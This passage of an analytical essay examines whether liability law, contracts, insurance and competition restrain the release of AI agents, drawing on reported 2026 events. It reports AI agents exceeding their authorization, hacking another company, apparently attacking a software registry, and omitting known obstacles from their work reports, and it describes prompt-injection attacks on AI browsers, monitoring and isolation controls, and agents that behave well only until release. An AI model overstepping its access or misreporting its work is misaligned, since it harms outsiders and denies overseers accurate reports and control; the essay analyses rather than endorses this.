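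OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Bloomberg (2026) that the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done. Both are control problems, since a user who receives a misleading report can't easily correct what the agent did. No outsider forced the cancellation, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to go ahead with the model because competitors were gaining on it. Between September and mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index of overall ability, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat it on some coding tests, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

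### The terms for resuming

After the August pause, OpenAI required stronger isolation for training that runs code, along with tighter network limits and wider monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said researchers would have to wait as long as it took to meet the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

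These measures evidently weren't enough, because the September incident came 23 days after the largest run restarted. This time OpenAI had its own agents look for weaknesses in the training systems and repaired what they found. Since training resumed on 1 October, the models have practised on a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. OpenAI says it will keep them offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company hasn't described those safeguards.

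OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. Outsiders have checked only part of the work. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

### What OpenAI now requires at each stage

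On 18 November, a day after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale, OpenAI set out its new rules. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concedes that the rules "slow the pace of model releases". A model must pass one safety review before internal deployment and another before external deployment. OpenAI also now prepares safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

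During research, OpenAI assumes that it can't yet trust the model. It isolates the model, keeps it off the live internet, and continually has its strongest models test whether the barriers hold. Once the model is deployed internally, employees can let it use the internet, Slack, and the company's code and infrastructure. Isolation is weaker at this stage, so OpenAI relies more on the model's training and on live monitoring for data leaks and attempts to get past restrictions. Customers' agents run under similar monitoring, which can stop a task automatically. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the agent continues, while in software built on OpenAI's models the task simply stops.

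OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks that have nothing to do with cybersecurity. That makes the agent less useful for the unsupervised jobs that its persistence was supposed to allow. The extra computing is a smaller drawback. OpenAI estimates that its internal monitoring adds 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. If an agent does a task for 3% of what a person would cost, as Redwood Research estimates, a 20% surcharge raises that to 3.6%.

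OpenAI hasn't published how much the new rules have delayed its models. It released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart, which is not a long gap between flagship products. The rules may matter more for later models, since OpenAI needs stronger evidence of good behaviour as the models gain access to more systems.

### Models released in the meantime

Customers lost little during the 50-day gap. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, and OpenAI released several related models. One was GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI sold widely even though it rates the model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI kept the protections it had built for GPT-6 Astra and said Terra was more likely than its predecessor to stay within scope and to admit what it couldn't do. It also said Terra matched GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at a tenth of the price per token. On 5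 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a product for security work.

These releases are consistent with OpenAI screening each model separately, holding back the one that failed and selling those that passed. They also show that holding back one model does little to limit agents in general. A business that wanted to automate its invoices in October could buy a cheaper agent than it could have in August, and one about as capable as OpenAI's flagship. The delay in releasing GPT-6.1 Astra didn't hold up the kind of work that Terra could do.

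### AI browsers

OpenAI had been less cautious with AI browsers. An agent in these browsers reads web pages, clicks links and fills in forms, often while logged in to the user's email or bank account. Any page can carry a prompt injection, such as hidden instructions in a stranger's product review to forward the user's messages. The search company Perplexity launched its Comet browser in July 2025, and OpenAI launched Atlas that October.

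OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, acknowledged in the week of the launch that prompt injection was still unsolved. Two months later, according to ITPro, OpenAI said it was "unlikely to ever be fully" solved. The company released the product without waiting for a solution. It offered one mode in which the agent worked without access to the user's accounts, and another in which the user had to watch it on sensitive sites. In December 2025 the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers for the time being.

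Anthropic released its browser agent more gradually. In August 2025 it gave the agent to 1,000 subscribers, after tests in which prompt injections succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. By November it had reduced the rate to about 1% with a newer model, and in December it opened the agent to all paying subscribers. The problem delayed a full release by about four months, and Anthropic went ahead while still describing a 1% rate as a meaningful risk. If 10,000 agents read a page with a hidden instruction that works 1% of the time, about 100 of them will follow it.

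The attacks have probably become harder since then, but nobody has announced a solution. OpenAI says that GPT-6.1 Terra did well in its prompt-injection tests. Many of its recent models are meant to power agents such as Dots, which browse the web and use apps on a person's behalf. OpenAI therefore lets its models use the live internet for customers, though it keeps them off it in training. This makes some sense, because a model in training hasn't yet passed its safety review and the finished product has more safeguards. But those safeguards don't remove the risk, which OpenAI has described as probably permanent.

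OpenAI may have treated Atlas and GPT-6.1 Astra differently because of who would be hurt and who would be blamed. A prompt injection usually harms one user at a time, and a criminal is at least partly responsible. If an agent hacks another company on its own initiative, the developer has no criminal to blame. OpenAI may also have become more careful after the Hugging Face hack, which happened between the two decisions, made in October 2025 and September 2026.

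### Agents that never reach the public

Holding back a public release restrains an agent only if the developer also stops using it. Anthropic kept using Mythos internally while withholding it from the public, and OpenAI's staff were using the GPT-6.2 models before customers could buy them. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares the Hugging Face hack to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't passengers.

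This is a serious gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which relies mainly on the market to discourage poorly controlled agents. A developer testing its own agent has no customer to lose and may gain a great deal from the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports a survey that asked the company's researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Managers who value an agent that much will be reluctant to switch it off, especially when most of the possible harm would fall on outsiders.

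The pauses in August and September covered training and some internal work, so they restrained agents in use, but not for long. The median researcher's use of agents reached $2,400 a day in October at list prices, up 62% from September. Part of that increase may be a recovery from the pause. If the pause had stopped all use for 11 of September's 30 days, a return to the earlier level alone would have raised the monthly average by 58%. Researchers could probably still use weaker models during the pause, in which case the recovery was smaller and the underlying growth larger.

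OpenAI's rules now cover development and internal deployment. The *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, already required safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level, whatever the plans for release. The safety review before internal deployment goes further and responds to a recommendation in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before it begins, rather than afterwards. However, the framework lets OpenAI's leaders reject the advice of the internal group that oversees it, a power the institute wants removed. Outsiders can see when a product goes on sale, but they have to rely on the company's account of what its agents do before then.

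### Control, publicity or fear of regulation

The holds also suited OpenAI's image, since it was preparing to go public and its agents had just hacked another company. The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами* notes that OpenAI announced its August slowdown a week after Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that AI companies stop development. News that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra came the day before AI executives met President Trump at the White House.

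The dates support this explanation less than they first appear to. On 18 August, OpenAI said the two-week pause was already over, so it must have begun by 4 August, before Sanders made his demand. By OpenAI's account, the September pause began on the day of the incident, five days before the company made it public. The Wall Street Journal was first to report the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI may not have chosen when that news came out.

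OpenAI's actions during the pauses also suggest a real concern with control. It spent heavily on searching for weaknesses, found them, and kept its models offline after training resumed. If it had wanted only headlines, it could have announced a pause and changed much less. Fear of regulation is harder to rule out as a motive, because a company that expects new laws has good reason to fix its security first. OpenAI's leaders were also calling for limits on the whole industry, and releasing a model they knew to be overreaching would have been awkward.

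The release of GPT-6.2 Astra gives some idea of the standard that OpenAI applied. According to the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, which customers already had, on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Poor reporting was one of the two faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model may still be a clear improvement on the shelved one, but OpenAI compared it only with GPT-6 Astra.

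## Who pays when an agent causes harm

The argument's second premise is that the people who decide to release or deploy an agent bear the losses it causes. Whether they do depends on liability law, on the contracts between developers and their customers, and on who has insurance. A developer that delays an agent gives up sales, but it may lose very little by releasing the agent too early if somebody else suffers the harm.

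### Carelessness, defects and other people's acts

Someone harmed by an agent has to sue a person or a company, because software has no money and can't be a defendant. The most common claim is negligence. According to *Panel* (Keith, 2026), a report on a congressional discussion about agents, the claimant generally has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused an injury the law recognises.

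Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful, but the claimant still has to prove the defect. If the alleged defect is in the design, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design was available, which raises many of the same questions as asking whether the manufacturer took reasonable care.

Employers are also liable for harm their staff cause at work. If a delivery driver runs over a cyclist, the delivery company pays even if it chose and trained the driver well. This rule may not apply to AI agents in the same way, because American law uses the word "agent" differently. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the US law firm Dickinson Wright, explains that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it.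 The firm concludes that a company can't disown its AI agent's behaviour.

Classifying an agent as a tool rather than an employee also helps companies. An employer pays for an employee's careless mistake even if the employer did nothing wrong, while the user of a tool normally pays for an accident only if the user was careless. Dickinson Wright's summary, "if you use the tool, you own what the tool does", is therefore more accurate for agreements than for accidents. Nearly every US state has adopted a law under which an order placed by software can bind a company, even if no person reviewed it.

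### Following one loss

Suppose the refund shop's agent can open a courier company's delivery records to confirm that returns have arrived. A clerk tells it to clear up duplicate claims, and it deletes 40,000 of the courier's records, which cost $200,000 to rebuild.

The clerk is the user, and the courier could sue the clerk for giving a careless instruction. The courier would gain little, because few clerks have $200,000. If the clerk was careless at work, the shop is liable anyway.

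The courier has a better claim against the shop. If the two have a contract that covers damage to records, the courier can rely on it. Otherwise the courier has to show that the shop was careless, for instance by letting the agent delete records it only needed to read. If the shop took sensible precautions and the agent found a way to delete the records anyway, the courier might recover nothing.

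The model's developer has the most money but is the hardest to hold liable. It has no contract with the courier, so the courier would need to prove that the developer was careless or the model was defective. The developer would reply that the shop chose what the agent could access. If a third company built the scaffold, the developer and the shop could both blame that company.

Whomever the courier sues for negligence or a defect, it may also struggle to recover its losses. American courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss, without injury or damage to property, and they disagree about whether data counts as property. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil claims for losses of at least $5,000, but it covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. The courier had given the agent access, and nobody at the shop meant to harm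 the courier.

The people who made the decisions may therefore pay for all of this loss or none of it. The shop is the most likely to pay, so it has a much stronger reason than the developer to restrict the agent.

When a developer's own agent causes harm during testing, the developer is also the user and the deploying firm, so it has nobody else to blame. The victims of OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face had not signed a contract accepting the risk of the tests. A claimant would still have to prove carelessness, a defect or intent.

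### What courts have decided

The best-known ruling concerns Air Canada's chatbot. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) recounts that Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused the refund because its real policy didn't allow later claims.

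In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because its chatbot gave a wrong answer about its policy. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was in effect a separate entity responsible for its own answers. It also held that the wrong answer wasn't excused by the correct policy appearing elsewhere on the airline's website.

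The ruling makes it hard for a company to avoid blame for what its software tells customers, but it does less to deter companies from using agents. The award was about C$812 including interest and fees, the tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Moffatt, a customer, also had the chatbot's answer in writing, which is far easier to prove than a chain of actions inside a database.

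American judges have let claims against AI companies proceed but haven't yet decided who should win. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to go forward. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the product was defective. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a court in California let a job applicant argue that Workday, which sells AI hiring software, acted as the employers' agent and could be liable for discrimination. If the theory succeeds, some responsibility would move from the businesses that use such software to the company that sells it.

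Two suits over OpenAI's agents could matter more. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued under California's computer fraud and unfair competition laws. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI has responded to the nonprofit partly by pointing out that it slowed development and held back a model that didn't meet its safety standards. A developer facing lawsuits therefore has another reason to delay a troublesome model, because the delay may help it show that it took care.

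### How much care is worth taking

In 1947 a US appeals court had to decide whether a barge owner was careless to leave a barge unattended in New York harbour, where it broke loose and sank. Judge Learned Hand proposed comparing the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L). An owner who skips a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

If the precaution lowers the risk without removing it, P is the reduction in probability. Suppose the shop's agent has a 2% chance of wiping the courier's records in a given year. Giving it read-only access costs $2,000 in engineering time and cuts the chance to 0.2%. This prevents an expected loss of $3,600 (1.8% of $200,000), so a shop that skips it is careless. Having a clerk approve every action might cost another $15,000 and prevent the remaining $400 of expected loss, so the shop can reasonably do without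 it.

Under negligence, the courier bears that remaining $400, while under strict liability the shop does. The amount is trivial for one shop, but a company running 1,000 such agents would leave outsiders with expected losses of $400,000 a year without ever being negligent. The legal economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that negligence therefore gives people too little reason to limit how much of a risky activity they do, however carefully they do it. So negligence law encourages companies to add safeguards to their agents more than to deploy fewer of them.

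Shavell also described the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A firm that can't pay for the whole of a loss takes too little care, because it ignores the part it could never pay. For example, a start-up with $1 million in assets might have an agent with a 1% chance of causing a $20 million loss. A $50,000 safeguard would remove the risk and prevent $200,000 of expected harm. But the start-up can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $10,000, which is less than the safeguard costs. It would need at least $5 million in assets before the safeguard paid for itself.

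Stricter liability can't solve this, because it doesn't give the start-up any more money to pay with. In the deployment condition, its share of the loss stays at 5% whatever the courts decide. Making the better-funded model developer liable as well would help, as would requiring the start-up to buy insurance.

Unclear law could slow the release of agents or speed it up. Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in 1986 that uncertainty about a legal standard can lead people to take too little care or too much. If courts would hold a careless shop liable only 40% of the time, the shop's expected payment for letting an agent keep deletion rights is $1,600. Read-only access would cost $2,000, so the shop lets the agent keep them.

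Uncertainty has the opposite effect when extra care greatly reduces the chance of blame. Suppose another shop's agent needs permission to delete records, and the shop thinks a court would be 90% likely to blame it for an accident. An outside audit costs $3,000. It cuts the chance of an accident only from 2% to 1.5%, but the chance of blame from 90% to 10%. The shop's expected payment falls from $3,600 to $300, so it buys the audit, even though this prevents only $1,000 of expected harm. If the agent earns the shop less than the audit costs, the shop might stop using the agent.

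Large companies with legal departments are more likely to respond in this second way, because they are easy to identify and have money to lose. Small businesses that don't expect to be sued are more likely to go ahead.

### Whether agents are too opaque for the courts

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that tort law, the law of compensation for harm, can deal with agents after some refinement. He is replying to the many scholars who think AI needs new rules. In their view, AI systems are so opaque and unpredictable that a victim can't show what caused the harm or that anyone should have foreseen it.

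Herbosch answers that AI mostly resembles ordinary products and that courts have dealt with uncertain causes before. In medical malpractice cases, for example, some American courts award damages for the lost chance of recovery when nobody can be sure whether the right treatment would have cured the patient. If a missing safeguard would have had a 30% chance of saving the courier's records, the courier would receive $60,000 under the same method. Herbosch also proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would fit AI into a category courts already know.

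He accepts that harder questions arise with very complex systems and with systems that mostly benefit people other than those who build or deploy them. Suppose a medical agent is worth $10 million to patients, earns its developer $1 million and causes $2 million of harm. If the developer must pay for all the harm, it will withdraw a product that does far more good than damage.

Herbosch has the stronger argument about the courier's loss. The courier needs to show that the shop had no good reason to give the agent permission to delete the records, and it can use access logs to do so. It doesn't need to explain why the model deleted them. A lawsuit costs more when several parties contributed to the harm, but it is still possible because courts have long divided blame among manufacturers, suppliers and users. However, panellists at the discussion Keith reported expected trouble when several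 parties had modified an open model, or when nobody intended what the agent did.

Opacity is a more serious obstacle when the victim can't tell whose agent caused the harm. In May 2026, an attack involving hundreds of software packages forced RubyGems, a registry for programmers, to pause new sign-ups. Independent researchers later linked the attack to a swarm of OpenAI's agents, partly because some packages had "oai" in their names. OpenAI has said it is investigating. Refining the law would not help a victim who can't identify a defendant, so the developer of an agent that leaves fewer clues might never have to pay for the harm.

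### How contracts move the loss

Developers and their customers can decide in advance who pays. Dickinson Wright warns that a major provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for AI mistakes. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* traces this wording to Meta's terms, which took effect on 30 October 2026 and apply to any business that uses Meta's products commercially, including companies that only run a Facebook page or a WhatsApp account.

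Meta also requires businesses to cover its costs if someone sues over their use of its business agents. If an agent misstated a refund policy, the business could face both its customer's claim and Meta's legal bill, whereas Air Canada had to pay only its customer.

Anthropic's customers also bear most of the risk, although Anthropic doesn't use the phrase "solely responsible". Its *Commercial Terms of Service* make each customer responsible for all activity under its account and for deciding where human review is appropriate. Anthropic promises to defend paying customers against claims that their use of its services infringed someone's intellectual property, but it makes no similar promise about an agent that deletes records or sends money to the wrong person.

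The table compares these terms with the terms for unfinished products in Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* and with OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*, which apply to shops that supply product information to OpenAI.

| Terms | Limit on what the provider owes the customer | Who covers claims by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, commercial | Fees for the previous 12 months; nothing for lost data or profits | Anthropic covers intellectual property claims; the customer covers claims related to its inputs or its misuse of the service |
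| Anthropic, beta services | $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less | Anthropic owes the customer no cover |
| OpenAI, merchant feed | $1,000 | The merchant covers OpenAI |
| Meta, business agents | Nothing for lost profits, lost revenue or indirect losses | The customer covers Meta |

If the refund shop pays Anthropic $6,000 a year and owes the courier $200,000 in compensation, it can recover at most 3% of the compensation from Anthropic. It would probably recover nothing, because the terms exclude lost data and indirect losses, even in claims for negligence or strict product liability. The beta terms also reduce Anthropic's financial risk in releasing an agent early, because Anthropic warns customers that beta products may not be suitable for production use and owes them less if one fails.

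An OpenAI services agreement from June 2025 likewise makes the customer responsible for everything that happens under its account. In November 2026, OpenAI released terms for its new ChatGPT Business Hub that seemed to make businesses give up many kinds of legal claims. OpenAI narrowed the terms on the day a reporter asked about them, according to Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns*. Under the revised terms, businesses still release OpenAI from claims arising from their own business agents.

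Suppliers in Britain behave similarly. Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI* reports that they usually refuse to guarantee an agent's accuracy and often sell it under an ordinary software contract with a few extra clauses. British law implies a duty to provide a service with reasonable care and skill, but a supplier can meet that duty and still deliver an agent that makes mistakes.

The courier never agreed to Anthropic's terms, so those terms can't stop it from suing Anthropic directly. But the shop promises to cover claims related to its inputs, and an agent's instructions are inputs, so Anthropic might try to pass even that cost back to the shop. A customer may also get past a liability cap by proving gross negligence. Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that should buy ten chairs at $100 each but instead buys one chair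 1,000 times, spending $100,000 instead of $1,000. The customer might argue that no competent provider would have let this happen.

Banks are passing losses to customers who use their own agents. Realtid's *Bankerna* reports that since 24 November Wells Fargo has treated an agent's instructions as the customer's own, even when the agent exceeds its authority. A customer who revokes an agent's permission must keep proof of the revocation and remains liable until the bank learns of it. Under US rules, customers who give someone else access to an account are generally liable for that person's transfers until they notify the bank, and Wells Fargo appears to be extending this principle to software. Citi has also made customers responsible if an outside AI tool leaks their login details, but the new terms don't cover Citi's own agents.

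Under these contracts, a developer may owe only a few thousand dollars when an agent fails at a customer's business, and the customer bears most of the loss. This makes the second premise weaker for developers and stronger for customers.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union has extended strict product liability to software, including AI. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which was also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A court can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. A company can't use a contract to escape this liability to the injured person.

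This addresses much of the worry about opacity, but only for individuals. The directive gives businesses no right to claim, and it covers the destruction of data only if the data isn't used for professional purposes. A family could sue under it if an agent deleted their photographs, but the courier couldn't.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims easier for businesses too, by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume a causal link. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. European businesses therefore have to rely on each country's negligence and contract law.

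Since 1 January 2026, California law has barred defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out an argument like Air Canada's. The law creates no new right to sue, and a defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it or shares the blame with someone else.

Congress has considered several broader changes. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the senators introduced the bill, while the news site MeriTalk reports only an announcement. According to MeriTalk, the bill would apply the federal hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" damage or loss. Developers would face civil and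 criminal liability if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

That standard for developers would be demanding, since every leading developer now has reason to know what its agents can do. The standard for operators is less clear, because a court would find it hard to define recklessness in software. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley described the standard more conventionally, as liability for users who "deploy the agents in a reckless way". Both versions cover only hacking, so they might not help the courier, which had let the agent into its system.

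Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers and would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The Act was still a draft when Trahan put it forward on 7 October (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

Other proposals would restrict contract terms that limit liability or waive duties. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026) describes a discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March. The draft would make developers strictly liable for some harms, let victims pursue developers and deployers together, and void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on agents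 in July. That bill grew out of a draft that would hold providers to duties resembling a trustee's. FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* notes that a contract couldn't waive those duties.

An older bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would treat AI systems as products. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*, the bill would make deployers liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. A shop that carelessly ran an unmodified agent might escape liability under it, although ordinary negligence law could still apply.

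Dickinson Wright wrote that, as of 9 November, no federal statute specifically addressed liability for AI agents. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, so these proposals may not pass. They could still affect product decisions before any passes, because a developer planning a product for 2028 has to guess what the law will be.

### Why insurers find agents difficult

Insurance can restrain a company that liability law doesn't reach. A lender, landlord or large customer may insist that the company be insured, and an insurer may refuse or require safeguards. Insurance can also encourage deployment, because it replaces an uncertain loss with a known annual cost. If the refund shop pays a $5,000 annual premium and its agent handles 20,000 refunds a year, insurance adds 25 cents to the cost of each refund.

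To set that premium, an insurer needs to know how often agents fail and how much the failures cost. The record of agent failures is very short compared with the centuries of records insurers have for fires. It also goes out of date quickly, because claims involving last year's model are weak evidence of how often its replacement will delete a database.

An even harder problem is that many customers may suffer the same failure at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 shops, each with a 1% annual chance of a $200,000 loss, so that it expects to pay $20 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total will stay below $26 million in nearly every year, and the insurer can safely charge $26 million in annual premiums. If all the shops use the same model and one bad update makes every agent fail together, the average is still $20 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of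 100 and $2 billion in the other, about 77 years of premiums.

In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that became available in January 2026.

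Even without these exclusions, a standard general liability policy in the United States would probably not have paid for the courier's records. Such policies cover injuries and damage to tangible property, and don't treat electronic data as tangible. The refund shop would need cyber or professional liability insurance, and would have to check whether it covers damage done by the shop's own agent when no hacker was involved.

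Other insurers see a new market. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, began offering cover backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Armilla gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. An insurer can measure such a decline, but a rare disaster doesn't lower the average much, and an agent that was always mediocre shows no decline. The policy is therefore better suited to a customer-service agent that gradually gets worse than to an agent that deletes a database.

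The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has tried to base insurance on AIUC-1, a safety standard for agents. Developers have their agents tested and audited against the standard, and the results help insurers decide whether to cover them. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, announced insurance on this basis in early 2026. If the tests are good, the insurer gives customers evidence about failures that they couldn't afford to collect themselves. But the agents most likely to pass have narrow jobs, so such a standard probably speeds up the release of limited agents more than broadly autonomous ones.

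Nuclear power is a precedent for using insurance to help release a technology. In the 1950s, private insurers wouldn't cover the worst reactor accidents, and companies hesitated to build reactors without that cover. In 1957 the US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to carry insurance and capped their liability. The panel Keith reported on discussed mandatory insurance for catastrophic AI risks on this model. Such insurance would ensure that victims had someone to collect from, which would reduce the judgment-proof problem. However, a liability cap would still leave developers bearing only part of a very large loss, and they might release agents sooner than they would if they feared ruin.

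The leading developers have released agents without full insurance cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, well below what it might owe in the lawsuits it faced. The newspaper also said that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to meet claims. Both released much more capable agents in 2026. A small supplier that can't set aside hundreds of millions of dollars would find it harder to go without cover, especially if its customers demanded proof of insurance.

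### Deployments that liability has stopped

There are few public examples of agents being withdrawn or held back because of liability. Air Canada's chatbot seemed to have disappeared from its website by the time the ruling made news in February 2024, according to Ars Technica, but the case may not have been the reason. It is even harder to find examples of a company abandoning an agent because nobody would insure it.

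Companies rarely announce that a lawyer rejected a project, so the public record will understate how often this happens. The Dataiku polls suggest that concerns about accountability have caused many delays, though builders ranked compliance low among their difficulties.

Banks are the clearest case of businesses refusing agents partly to avoid losses. Realtid reports that JPMorgan Chase's terms have barred third parties from logging in with customers' details since 27 October, and that a customer who lets an outside AI in anyway assumes all the risk. Bank of America has warned customers against giving agents their login details. Banks also have commercial reasons to keep outside agents out. An agent that moved savings to whichever account paid the most interest would make deposits more expensive for banks, and the banks are building their own agents.

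Florida's lawsuit could restrain releases much more directly. The state wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures approved by a third party. If it succeeded, OpenAI would need that approval before building its next model, so it could no longer treat harm to outsiders as something to pay for later. The request was still pending in early November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17.

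## Whether competition overrides caution

Florida's lawsuit could stop only OpenAI, so if the state won, Anthropic and Google could go on releasing agents while OpenAI waited for approval. The argument's last premise is that competition does not force companies to release agents they would otherwise hold back. That premise fails if a company that expects to lose money on a bad agent expects to lose more by letting a competitor release first.

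### Why agents beat advisers

Some researchers hoped to avoid the dangers of autonomous AI by building "tool AIs", which only give advice, much as a route planner suggests a route while a person drives. The essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that reliance on tool AIs wouldn't last, because agents would be more commercially valuable and become more intelligent.

The commercial argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times faster. Suppose the refund agent takes 30 seconds and the clerk takes two minutes to approve its work. The clerk accounts for 80% of the time, so refunds would be only 1.25 times faster even if the agent were instantaneous. Removing the clerk would make them five times faster. As the software gets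 faster, the person accounts for more of the delay, and the company gains more by removing the person.

People can also make results worse. In "advanced chess", where players consult chess programs, the human partner at first improved on the program's choices. From around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, decided more and more games.

Gwern's argument about intelligence is that an agent can choose which data to study, run experiments and decide how long to work on a problem. This describes coding agents well, since they run their code and learn from the errors. But language models gained much of their ability by predicting text that people had already written, which involves no action. The commercial argument matters more for release. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page by the campaigners behind the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also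 argues that AI companies build agents because their users want them.

Gwern concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing together could slow or stop the adoption of agents. He expects people to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse", and an agent that leaks bank details is considerably worse than a clerk. He therefore predicts that competition will push companies towards agents, but not how soon they will adopt them. He also says little about arrangements between advice and full autonomy, such as having the clerk review only the larger refunds.

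### Why people might release what they can't control

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered a narrower danger, that capable agents might seek power against their designers' wishes. He starts with the reasons to expect restraint from developers. People would stop flying if engineers couldn't build planes that stayed in the air, and a cleaning robot that killed the family cat would be hard to sell. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

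Carlsmith therefore doesn't expect companies to release agents that are obviously useless or dangerous. He worries about agents that do valuable work and behave well in tests, but go wrong later in conditions the tests didn't cover. A developer may release such an agent because outsiders would bear much of the harm, or because it fears losing its position to a rival. The developer may also have misread the tests, since an agent with goals of its own could behave well only until it is released.

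The risk of a careless release also grows with the number of developers. Suppose each developer has a 95% chance of being careful enough, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are careful enough is about 60% with ten developers, but only 21% with 30. The first to release an agent is also likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger, so an agent can be released too early even if the average developer judges the risk correctly.

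Carlsmith uses a thought experiment to illustrate how people can be tempted to use something dangerous because it is useful. Scientists breed chimpanzees more intelligent than humans, keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food for solving problems. The chimpanzees would take power if they got the chance, but they can also design vaccines. Carlsmith thinks many people would want to use them anyway in a pandemic. A company with a very capable but imperfectly controlled agent faces a similar temptation for commercial reasons.

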